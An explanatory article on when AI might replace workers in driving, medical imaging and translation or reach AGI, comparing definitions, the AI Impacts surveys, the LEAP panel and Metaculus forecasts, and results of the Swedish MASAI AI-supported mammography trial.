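# When AI might replace humans in transport, medical imaging and translation, and when it might match them across the board

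## What it means for a machine to replace a human worker

Forecasts of automation are estimates of when machines will do work that people now do for pay. Some cover a single occupation, such as driving, reading medical images or translation. All three attracted early predictions of replacement, which can now be checked against a long record. Other forecasts cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across most or all mental work. AI researchers, economists, companies and forecasting websites publish dates for these events, and the dates can differ by decades. Some of the difference comes from disagreement about how fast the technology will improve, but much of it arises because people use the same words for different events.

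### Tasks, jobs and dates

A task is one piece of work, such as reading a mammogram. A job is the bundle of tasks an employer pays a person to do. Researchers who estimate what AI could take over often start from the tasks listed for each job in O\*NET, an American database of occupations. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of how workers rate AI output, began with 18,786 O\*NET tasks and kept the 11,768 (63%) on which language models could save at least a tenth of the time, as estimated by OpenAI's GPT-4. This does not mean AI could replace workers in 63% of jobs, because the figure counts tasks, and saving a tenth of the time on a task is far short of doing it alone.

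Radiologists read X-rays and scans, but they also decide which scan a patient needs, take biopsies under ultrasound, discuss cases with surgeons and train juniors. Reading normal chest X-rays is one narrow part of this job that software might do. Even that task has to be defined carefully, because a program that labelled every X-ray normal would get all the normal ones right but miss every case of disease. A useful program would clear normal X-rays and pass the rest to a doctor, while missing no more disease than a competent radiologist would. The capability date is the day a program can first do this, whether or not any hospital uses it.

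A hospital that buys the program can run it alongside its radiologists, to sort the queue or flag what they overlooked. A doctor still reads every film, so the program has replaced nobody, even at this one task. Or the hospital can let the program report alone, so that a normal film goes back to the referring doctor without a radiologist having looked at it. The deployment date is when machines do a stated share of a task in ordinary use without a human doing it too. The share and the place both matter, because the first such report at one hospital could come many years before software handles half of a country's normal chest films. In between, a regulator has to license the product and someone has to accept liability for missed cancers, and better software does not settle either matter by itself.

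Displacement is a fall in the employment or pay of people in a job because machines do its tasks. Suppose the department employs 20 radiologists, who spend a tenth of their hours on chest films, and that normal films take up 60% of those hours. The software frees 6% of the department's time, or 1.2 posts. The head of department may leave the next vacancy empty, which is displacement even though nobody has lost a job. Or she may use the time to clear a backlog of CT scans, or need it for extra chest X-rays because family doctors order more once results come back in minutes. The outcome depends on the demand for scans and on the rest of the radiologists' job. Displacement can also happen before the software arrives, if the department stops hiring because it expects it.

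*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, was written for the American research organisation RAND. They similarly distinguish between the existence of a capability, its operational deployment and the onset of "societal transformation", in which they include productivity and national security as well as jobs. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

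History is a poor guide to the length of the gaps. Sarma and colleagues report that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence for short gaps than it looks, because someone who asks a chatbot for a draft and then corrects it is still doing part of the task.

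### Definitions of AGI

With the chest X-ray the event is fairly clear once someone has stated it properly. With AGI people disagree about the event itself.

The most demanding of the common definitions comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore aspects of tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as acceptance as a juror. They were also to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could arrive before machines actually replace workers. Because the definition includes cost, a robot that cleans a hospital ward as well as a human cleaner, but at three times the wage, does not count.

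AI Impacts asked other respondents about the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. FAOL too concerns feasibility, although Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording does not support. They say language models drafted most of their text, which is a reason to check its definitions against the originals. Read literally, HLMI implies FAOL, since occupations consist of tasks. Yet the researchers' pooled median for FAOL was 69 years later than their median for HLMI, so they can hardly have been taking the questions literally. Perhaps the word "occupation" brings to mind parts of a job that "task" does not.

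The label HLMI has also changed its meaning. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, used it for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". This definition covers most professions rather than every task and sets no condition on cost. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 round of AI Impacts' survey, argues that earlier surveys with less demanding definitions should, other things being equal, give earlier dates. A trend drawn across the two sets of answers would therefore reflect the change in definition as well as any change in opinion.

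OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is ambiguous, because one could count tasks, hours worked or wages paid, in one rich country or across the world, and get quite different answers. OpenAI's 2026 principles put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

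Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of its users, needs questions that somebody can eventually settle. Its question on "weakly general" AI, originally Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, therefore replaces the idea of generality with a checklist for a single system:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person by conversation;
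- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that only everyday knowledge can resolve;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, on less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", able for instance to explain its reasoning on an exam question, so four specialised programs sharing one interface would not qualify. None of the tasks on the list is a job in itself. A separate and harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has four conditions of its own, including general robotic capabilities.

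In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count a machine as AGI once it has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and is at least as good at each. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human cognition behind most modern intelligence tests. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each contributes up to 10% of a score, and 100% means AGI. They leave out physical abilities such as motor skill and touch, and state that the score does not directly predict automation or AI's spread through the economy.

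Adding up scores for ten equally weighted abilities can hide a serious weakness. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero for long-term memory storage scores 90%, which sounds nearly finished. But in people, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), an extreme deficit in one faculty typically impairs the whole. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give the same system zero. Both methods require full marks on every ability to reach 100%, but the choice between them matters a good deal to anyone extrapolating past scores to estimate when AI will get there.

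A hypothetical system works entirely through a computer. It converses like a person and masters an unfamiliar video game in an afternoon. It translates, keeps accounts, writes software and reads scans as well as an experienced professional, at a fraction of the wage. It has no body, and it loses everything it learned in a session when that session ends.

| Definition | What it takes | Physical work | The imagined system |
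|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Counts | Fails: it cannot clean a ward |
| FAOL, AI Impacts | Machines feasible for every occupation, better and more cheaply | Counts | Fails for the same reason |
| AGI, OpenAI | Better than humans at most economically valuable work | Counts where it has economic value | Unclear: depends on how one counts "most" |
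| "Weakly general" AI, Metaculus | Four tests, one unified system | Does not count | Meets it |
| "General" AI, Metaculus | Four harder conditions | Robotics required | Fails |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on ten mental abilities | Does not count | Fails: at most 90% |

If the system had a lasting memory, it could meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition while still being unable to lift a patient. With a capable robot body as well, it could also satisfy the harder Metaculus question. It would still fall short of HLMI if the robot cost more per hour than a human cleaner. None of these definitions requires anyone to deploy the machine, so it could meet them all while all the world's radiologists kept their jobs.

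In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) ran a comparable exercise on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. Under economic definitions it was undecided, because there was too little evidence that machines had taken over labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is better evidence that different definitions give different verdicts than that any particular verdict is right.

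### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast spreads probability over many dates. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that the event has happened by year $t$. The median forecast is the year in which $F$ reaches 50%, and the 10% and 90% points are defined the same way. If someone's three points are 2029, 2036 and 2070, they give a 10% chance that the event happens by 2029 and a 10% chance that it still hasn't happened by 2070. A newspaper that prints only "2036" leaves out both of these chances. The median is also not a prediction that the event will happen in that year, since half of the probability lies later.

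Pooling many people's answers adds a further step. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the years at which they would put the chance of HLMI at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way each person supplied three points. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each set of three (a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters) and averaged the curves of all $n$ respondents:

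$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The pooled median is the year in which this average crosses 50%. It may not be a date that any respondent believes in, and a few changed answers can move it by decades. If slightly more than half of the respondents were certain of 2035 and the rest were certain of 2100, the pooled median would be 2035, but it would jump to 2100 if a few people switched to the later date. A gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so the method cannot properly represent a respondent who thinks the event may never happen.

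Other groups report the median respondent's forecast instead of an average curve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which draws on a standing panel of experts, reports one result in the form "the median expert gives a 50% probability of 2030 or earlier". That phrase contains two medians, one across experts and one across the possible dates in a forecast.

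Metaculus reports a median with a range in brackets. In February 2025, the pooled forecast for its harder AI question was April 2030, with a range from October 2026 to April 2038. The ends of the range are the 25% and 75% points, so it holds only half of the probability. Mistaking them for 10% and 90% points would make the forecasters seem much surer than they were. The range also extends more than twice as far after the median as before it, and 1.7% of the probability lay beyond 2199. The forecast gave a 75% chance that no system would meet the question's criteria by October 2026, so it would not be refuted if none did.

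Many published dates are also conditional. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". An unconditional probability must also include the chance of disruption. Suppose a forecaster gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2045 without disruption and a 10% chance with it, and thinks disruption is 20% likely. The unconditional chance by 2045 is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 42%, so the unconditional median is later than 2045. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether a deliberate slowdown by governments would count as "major negative disruption".

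The Forecasting Research Institute uses a different condition for its AGI date, which assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. If a panel thinks arrival before 2100 is 80% likely and its median date under that assumption is 2050, its unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If the panel thought arrival before 2100 was only 40% likely, its conditional median could still be 2050, but its unconditional median would not fall before 2100.

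For some questions, experts on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) predict how a panel will vote. The average expert thought that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that events had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario of AI progress. An expert can expect that share of the vote without giving the scenario a 23% chance of happening. The institute reworded its report to make this clear after readers objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

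From here on, near term means up to the end of 2030, middle term means 2031 to 2039, and long term means 2040 and after. The forecaster whose points are 2029, 2036 and 2070 has one in each period, so "middle term" describes only the median, 2036. Events in a single case can also fall in different periods. For example, software might read normal chest X-rays well enough in the near term, report on them without a radiologist across a country in the middle term, and reduce the number of radiologists in the long term or never.

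## Forecasts by AI researchers, expert panels and forecasting platforms

AI Impacts has the longest series of dated forecasts by people who work on AI. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. She kept the questions almost identical, so changes in the answers reflect changes in opinion or in who answered.

### The four AI Impacts surveys

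In 2016 and 2022, Grace's team invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, to take its survey. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and wrote to about 20,000 people, according to Grace's *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the results of that round. The fourth round came out in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates and response figures below for that round come from Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site.

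| Round | Venues | Answers analysed | Response rate | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 HLMI date, while Sandkühler and colleagues describe 2047 as 13 years earlier than in 2022, which makes it 2060.)

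The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are elapsed time, and the other 19 are a change in what researchers expect. Most of that change came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The release of ChatGPT between those rounds is the obvious explanation, but AI Impacts also widened its list of venues, so the two samples do not come from quite the same population. The further five-year change between 2023 and 2024 is easier to interpret because both rounds drew on the same six venues.

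Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, took 2047 as the latest survey median. The latest median is now 2042, but the newest answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, and none of the respondents had seen an AI model from 2025 or 2026 when they answered.

Grace's team assigned questions to respondents at random, and most questions went to between 5% and 50% of the sample. In 2023, 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents contributed to the HLMI estimate, according to the paper as quoted in Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey*. Because assignment was random, two groups who answered different versions of a question should differ only by chance, so any large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

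One such difference is the format of the answer. People who give a chance for each stated year (which AI Impacts calls the "fixed-years framing") have tended to imply later dates than people who give a year for each stated chance (the "fixed-probabilities framing"). AI Impacts pools both sets of answers, so its published median is a compromise between them.

The pooled date can also differ from the typical respondent's. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in 2016 the median respondent gave full automation of labour (FAOL) a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 200. The pooled curve reached 50% at about 120 years. A minority who expect FAOL to take many centuries can make the pooled date later in this way.

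### Dates for particular tasks

Besides HLMI and FAOL, the surveys cover several dozen narrower milestones (39 tasks in 2023) and a few whole occupations. In every case, respondents estimate when AI will be able to do the work, not when it will be adopted.

The table groups some of these forecasts by period. The 2016 forecasts come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and are still useful because they can be compared with a decade of experience. For 2023, the forecasts for the two software tasks come from Sandkühler and colleagues, the one for the song from AI Impacts' own summary, and the two for mathematics from VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, which gives them as 22 and 27 years away.

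| Period | Task or occupation | 50% chance by | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near term | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2022 | 2016 |
| | Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2016 |
| | Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | about 2025 | 2016 |
| | Write a high-school essay | 2026 | 2016 |
| | Drive a truck | 2027 | 2016 |
| | Build a website that processes payments | 2028 | 2023 |
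| | Download and fine-tune a language model | 2028 | 2023 |
| | Write a song that passes as a new one by Taylor Swift | 2028 | 2023 |
| Middle term | Work as a retail salesperson | 2031 | 2016 |
| Long term | Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | about 2045 | 2023 |
| | Write a bestselling novel | 2049 | 2016 |
| | Solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2050 | 2023 |
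| | Work as a surgeon | 2053 | 2016 |

The translation milestone requires the quality of someone who is fluent in both languages but has no skill as a translator. A researcher who expected it by 2024 was not predicting that machines would match professionals by then, let alone that publishers would stop hiring them. The truck milestone is stricter because it sets the same condition on quality and cost as FAOL. A truck that drives itself well on one motorway, with a person ready to take over at the exit, would not meet it.

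The best-known survey of AI researchers gives no date for radiology, although people have predicted for years that AI will replace radiologists. The occupation questions in the questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022) cover truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and the image tasks involve recognising unfamiliar objects in general rather than finding disease on a scan. The date for surgeons, the only medical occupation included, is no guide to radiology because so much of a surgeon's work is done by hand.

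The 2016 respondents expected AI to fold laundry four years before it could write high-school essays, but essay writing came first. They also expected AI to produce publishable theorems in about 43 years, near 2060. By 2023 that forecast had moved about 15 years earlier, with a solution to a famous open problem expected only five years after it. AI has advanced quickly in mathematics since then, so I would rely least on the table's two mathematics dates.

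### The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour

In the latest round, the 50% date for FAOL is 56 years later than the one for HLMI, even though achieving HLMI would also mean achieving FAOL. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, but think that differences in how the two were defined and asked about explain part of it.

AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. But besides their key terms, the questions also differ in what came before them. The HLMI group went more or less straight to machines that can do "every task". The FAOL group first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and only then gave a date for all occupations. Someone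 who has just picked, say, a judge or a nursery teacher has a hard case in mind, which the phrase "every task" does not suggest, and the date for all occupations cannot come before the date for that one.

A second difference is that only the HLMI question sets the condition about disruption to science, so someone who expects a war or a ban could consistently give a later date for FAOL. The 2023 results allow a rough check on how much this could explain. Sandkühler and colleagues report a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, a rise of about two percentage points a year. If respondents saw a 20% risk of a disruption that would prevent automation for good, their unconditional chance would reach 10% when the conditional one reached 12.5%, only a year or two later. Yet FAOL did not reach 10% until 2037. On the same straight line, HLMI stands at about 30% in 2037, so respondents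 would have needed to think disruption about 67% likely for this to account for the whole delay. The list of occupations, and the hard case at the end of it, looks like the better explanation. Giving half of the FAOL group the question without the list would test this directly.

Changing the question moved the date by 56 years, about three times as much as the answer to the HLMI question moved over eight years of AI progress. This is a good reason not to treat 2042 as what AI researchers really think, since the same people would probably have given a much later date if asked another way.

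In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) treats the two questions as attempts to measure the same thing and combines them. The combined median for the 2023 round is 2073, compared with 2047 and 2116 for the separate questions. This seems more defensible than choosing one date to suit an argument, though it assumes that the two framings deserve similar trust. FAOL should count for more if the list of occupations makes people think harder, but for less if it fixes their attention on one unusual job. An average of the 2024 curves would have a median between 2042 and 2098, so the researchers' 50% date falls in the long term under either question or any mixture of them.

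The direction of change is better supported than the dates. Both medians have moved earlier in each round since 2022, and the gap between them has shrunk from more than a century to 56 years. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the FAOL date moved nearly 30 years later while the HLMI date hardly changed. A date a century away falls on a very flat part of the curve, where small differences in the answers shift the year a lot.

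### Who answered the surveys

Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent the fourth survey to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Nine in ten of those invited did not answer, and if their views differ from those of the people who did, the pooled dates could be badly wrong.

Commenting on the 2023 results under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* by Grace (2024), a reader called lilly argued that researchers who are not worried about AI might never have opened the survey and would have answered differently if they had. Press criticism, such as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, also focused on the questions about human extinction. Lilly's objection also applies to the forecast dates if people who take advanced AI seriously expect it sooner.

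Grace replies that a 15% response is normal for a survey of this size. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but in which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. Her invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. The team paid respondents and sent many reminders, to bring in people with no special interest in the subject. Once people had started, few gave up: 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the last page, and the average question got an answer from 96% of those who saw it. (The question that most people skipped, at 10%, was when the occupation of AI researcher would become automatable.)

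These replies address people who dropped out of the survey better than people who never started it. Grace reports two kinds of evidence on the second group. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so committed worriers cannot make up much of the sample. The median answer on extinction was also the same, 5%, among respondents who had barely thought about the matter. This is a strong check on the extinction figure, but it does not show whether those respondents would give the same date for HLMI.

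The most useful evidence on dates comes from comparing respondents with non-respondents. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for this would make the pooled date earlier, whereas critics of the survey tend to suspect it should be later. The change would be small because this group's response rate was only 16% below average, even though opinions can differ widely by region. In 2016, Asian respondents expected HLMI in 30 years and North Americans in 74.

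The survey's invitation list has limits that a higher response rate would not fix. Portfolio reports that the authors think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the list is drawn. These researchers see new systems first and also have the most to gain from optimism about them. None of the six venues specialises in robotics, medical imaging or translation. A specialist in learning theory may know little more than an informed outsider about why cloth is hard for a robot to handle, but her answer counts as much as a roboticist's. Grace herself says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

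### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute questions its LEAP panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry every month. It puts the same questions to superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting competitions, and to members of the public. The institute can therefore compare the three groups' answers and follow the same individuals over time.

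In the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI. Its definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as the human labour. (A footnote to the same post describes the bar as "top human performance", which is higher than the 90th percentile, but the criteria in the main text are the more detailed.)

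The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 on the same assumption. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065, which puts their median in the 2050s or early 2060s. These figures are approximate because the expert who gave the median probability may not have given the median date. All the dates are for the panel's agreement, which could come some time after the system itself.

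The panel also forecast AI models' time horizons on software tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures these as the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a skilled human would need. The median expert expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. When the wave opened, the longest such time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the wave closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Nearly all the progress that the experts had expected over eight months had appeared in under three weeks. Reaching eight hours would take a further 2.6-fold increase, and 2030 looks like a cautious date for it. This suggests that the panel was slow to adjust to the latest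 models. It does not show that 2050 is too late for AGI, since software tasks with clear success criteria are a small part of what the AGI definition demands.

LEAP also forecasts deployment. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which reports the first waves, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from about 0.3% at the end of 2024. Human drivers would still provide four trips in five, and if cheaper rides attract more passengers, the number of drivers could fall by less than a fifth or not at all. In another forecast, quoted in Portfolio, the panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%.

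On most questions the public expects less progress than the experts, and the median expert expects much less than the heads of the leading AI companies. The panel's views have shifted slightly. In both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the institute asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the American statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Changes in the sample cannot explain the rise, because the same people answered both times. But the rise is small, and 74% of all participants who answered twice stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

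The panel's question about scenarios for 2030, which describes slow, moderate and rapid progress, has drawn more criticism. One complaint is about turning shares of a future vote into probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* also objects that respondents had to choose among these three scenarios, so anyone who expected less progress than the "slow" one describes had to choose it anyway. Even in that scenario, robots in some modern homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though not as fast as most people and with occasional human guidance. A discussion under *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that Metaculus users, who tend to be optimistic about AI, have a median forecast of mid-2032 for a reliable, general household robot, which is after the scenario's deadline. However, the Metaculus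 question sets many conditions that the scenario does not. Still, a scale whose lowest option already assumes fairly substantial progress will make a panel look more confident of rapid change than it is.

### Metaculus

In February 2025, the Metaculus median for the harder of its two AGI questions, which requires robotics, was April 2030. By late July 2026, it was October 2032, among about 1,900 forecasters, while the median for the question on "weakly general" AI was August 2028. The choice of definition therefore changes the forecast by about four years, even on one website where forecasters mostly share the same outlook.

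The passage of time alone could account for the median's move of two and a half years, to October 2032, so the move need not reflect a loss of confidence, even though AI progressed quickly over the period. Suppose someone held the February 2025 view, which gave a 25% chance of arrival by October 2026, and by mid-2026 had learned only that the event had not happened. Nearly a quarter of the original probability would be ruled out, and the new median would be the date by which the old forecast gave about a 61% chance of arrival. That date lies between the old median and the old 75% point in 2038, probably in the early part of the interval because the old curve was steeper there. October 2032 fits well. The advances of those 17 months seem to have been roughly what the forecasters had already assumed.

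The AI Impacts median has moved the other way, but the last survey answers date from December 2024, before the Metaculus comparison begins, so the two trends do not contradict each other.

### Comparing the groups

The dates from Metaculus (2032), AI researchers (2042) and LEAP (2050) are for three different events, so they don't show that Metaculus users are the most optimistic. Sarma and colleagues make a similar comparison when they contrast prediction markets and mathematical models, which have central dates in the 2030s, with the survey median for HLMI.

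HLMI includes physical work and must undercut human wages, whereas LEAP's AGI needs no body and may cost five times as much. A world with HLMI would therefore also have LEAP's AGI, with a small reservation about the 90th percentile, which allows a weaker comparison of the forecasts. AI researchers seem more optimistic than LEAP's experts, because they put HLMI at 2042 while the experts put AGI at 2050, even though HLMI is harder. But the same population of researchers put FAOL at 2098, which makes them seem much more pessimistic. The framing effect within one survey is bigger than the difference between the two groups, so the published medians do not show which group expects faster progress.

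A recent poll has the same problem, but worse. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. 22.3% of respondents said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the median respondent expects it around the end of the near term. These percentages are rough because the sample was small and not drawn at random from the field. The definition is also much easier to meet than HLMI, because it does not require a system to do every task or to do so at a lower cost.

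The same poll found that 52.4% think AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% say AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, at least 18% must hold both views. These respondents either expect the breakthrough within five years or think it has already happened and AGI exists.

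## Medical imaging: clinical trials and diagnostic tests of AI readers

The surveys of AI researchers give no date for radiology, so the evidence has to come from hospitals and direct tests of the software. By early 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medical devices in the United States, had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Ten years earlier, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. But the number of clearances is a poor guide to replacement, because a program that reads images can take any of four roles in a department, and a radiologist still reads the image in all but one of them.

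### Four roles for an image-reading program

In two of the roles, marking findings and sorting the queue, the radiologist still reads every image. Checking the AI's marks adds a step, so the benefit has to come mainly from better accuracy. Sorting changes only the order of the work, so that a patient with a suspected brain bleed, for example, gets treated sooner.

The third role, replacing one of two readers, exists only where two people read each image. European guidelines recommend double reading for mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. A program that replaces the second reader can eliminate up to half of the human readings, while a radiologist still looks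 at every woman's images. American clinics mostly use one reader per mammogram, so this role rarely applies there.

In the fourth role the program reports alone, and only this role counts towards a deployment date.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on the third role comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in southwest Sweden. When its final results came out in early 2026, it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported any, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

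The trial used Transpara, a commercial program that gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. In earlier studies of the same version, 87–90% of screen-detected cancers were among the examinations scoring 10, so a second reader would help most there. For scores of 8 and above, radiologists first read the images unaided and then looked at the program's marks. They were also instructed to recall any woman in the riskiest 1% unless the program's alarm was obviously false. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

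Between April 2021 and December 2022, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups. The women did not know their group, but the radiologists did, and each radiologist rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between a negative screening and the next one. The table's interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

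| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

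With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The trial's designers had decided in advance to accept the new method if it produced at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. The observed ratio of interval cancers was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The method passed because the upper limit was just below 1.20, but the interval includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presents the 12% difference as a reduction, whereas *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls it non-significant.

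The rise in sensitivity is significant but hard to interpret. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, even though random assignment should have made the groups about equally likely to have cancer. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in fifty. Most of the extra cancers must therefore be ones that would otherwise have surfaced after the two years of follow-up, or never. The expert panel interprets the result as a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most of the additional tumours were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had 23 more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and do not always become dangerous, although about half of those extra cases were high-grade. The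 next screening rounds should help settle the question, because if AI simply found cancers earlier, fewer should be left to find.

In MASAI, radiologists did 1.15 readings per woman with AI and 2.07 without it, including consensus meetings. That number cannot fall below one unless some mammograms go unread by radiologists, so MASAI achieved most of the saving that the third role allows. The 44% cut in readings does not mean 44% fewer breast radiologists, since reading is only part of their job.

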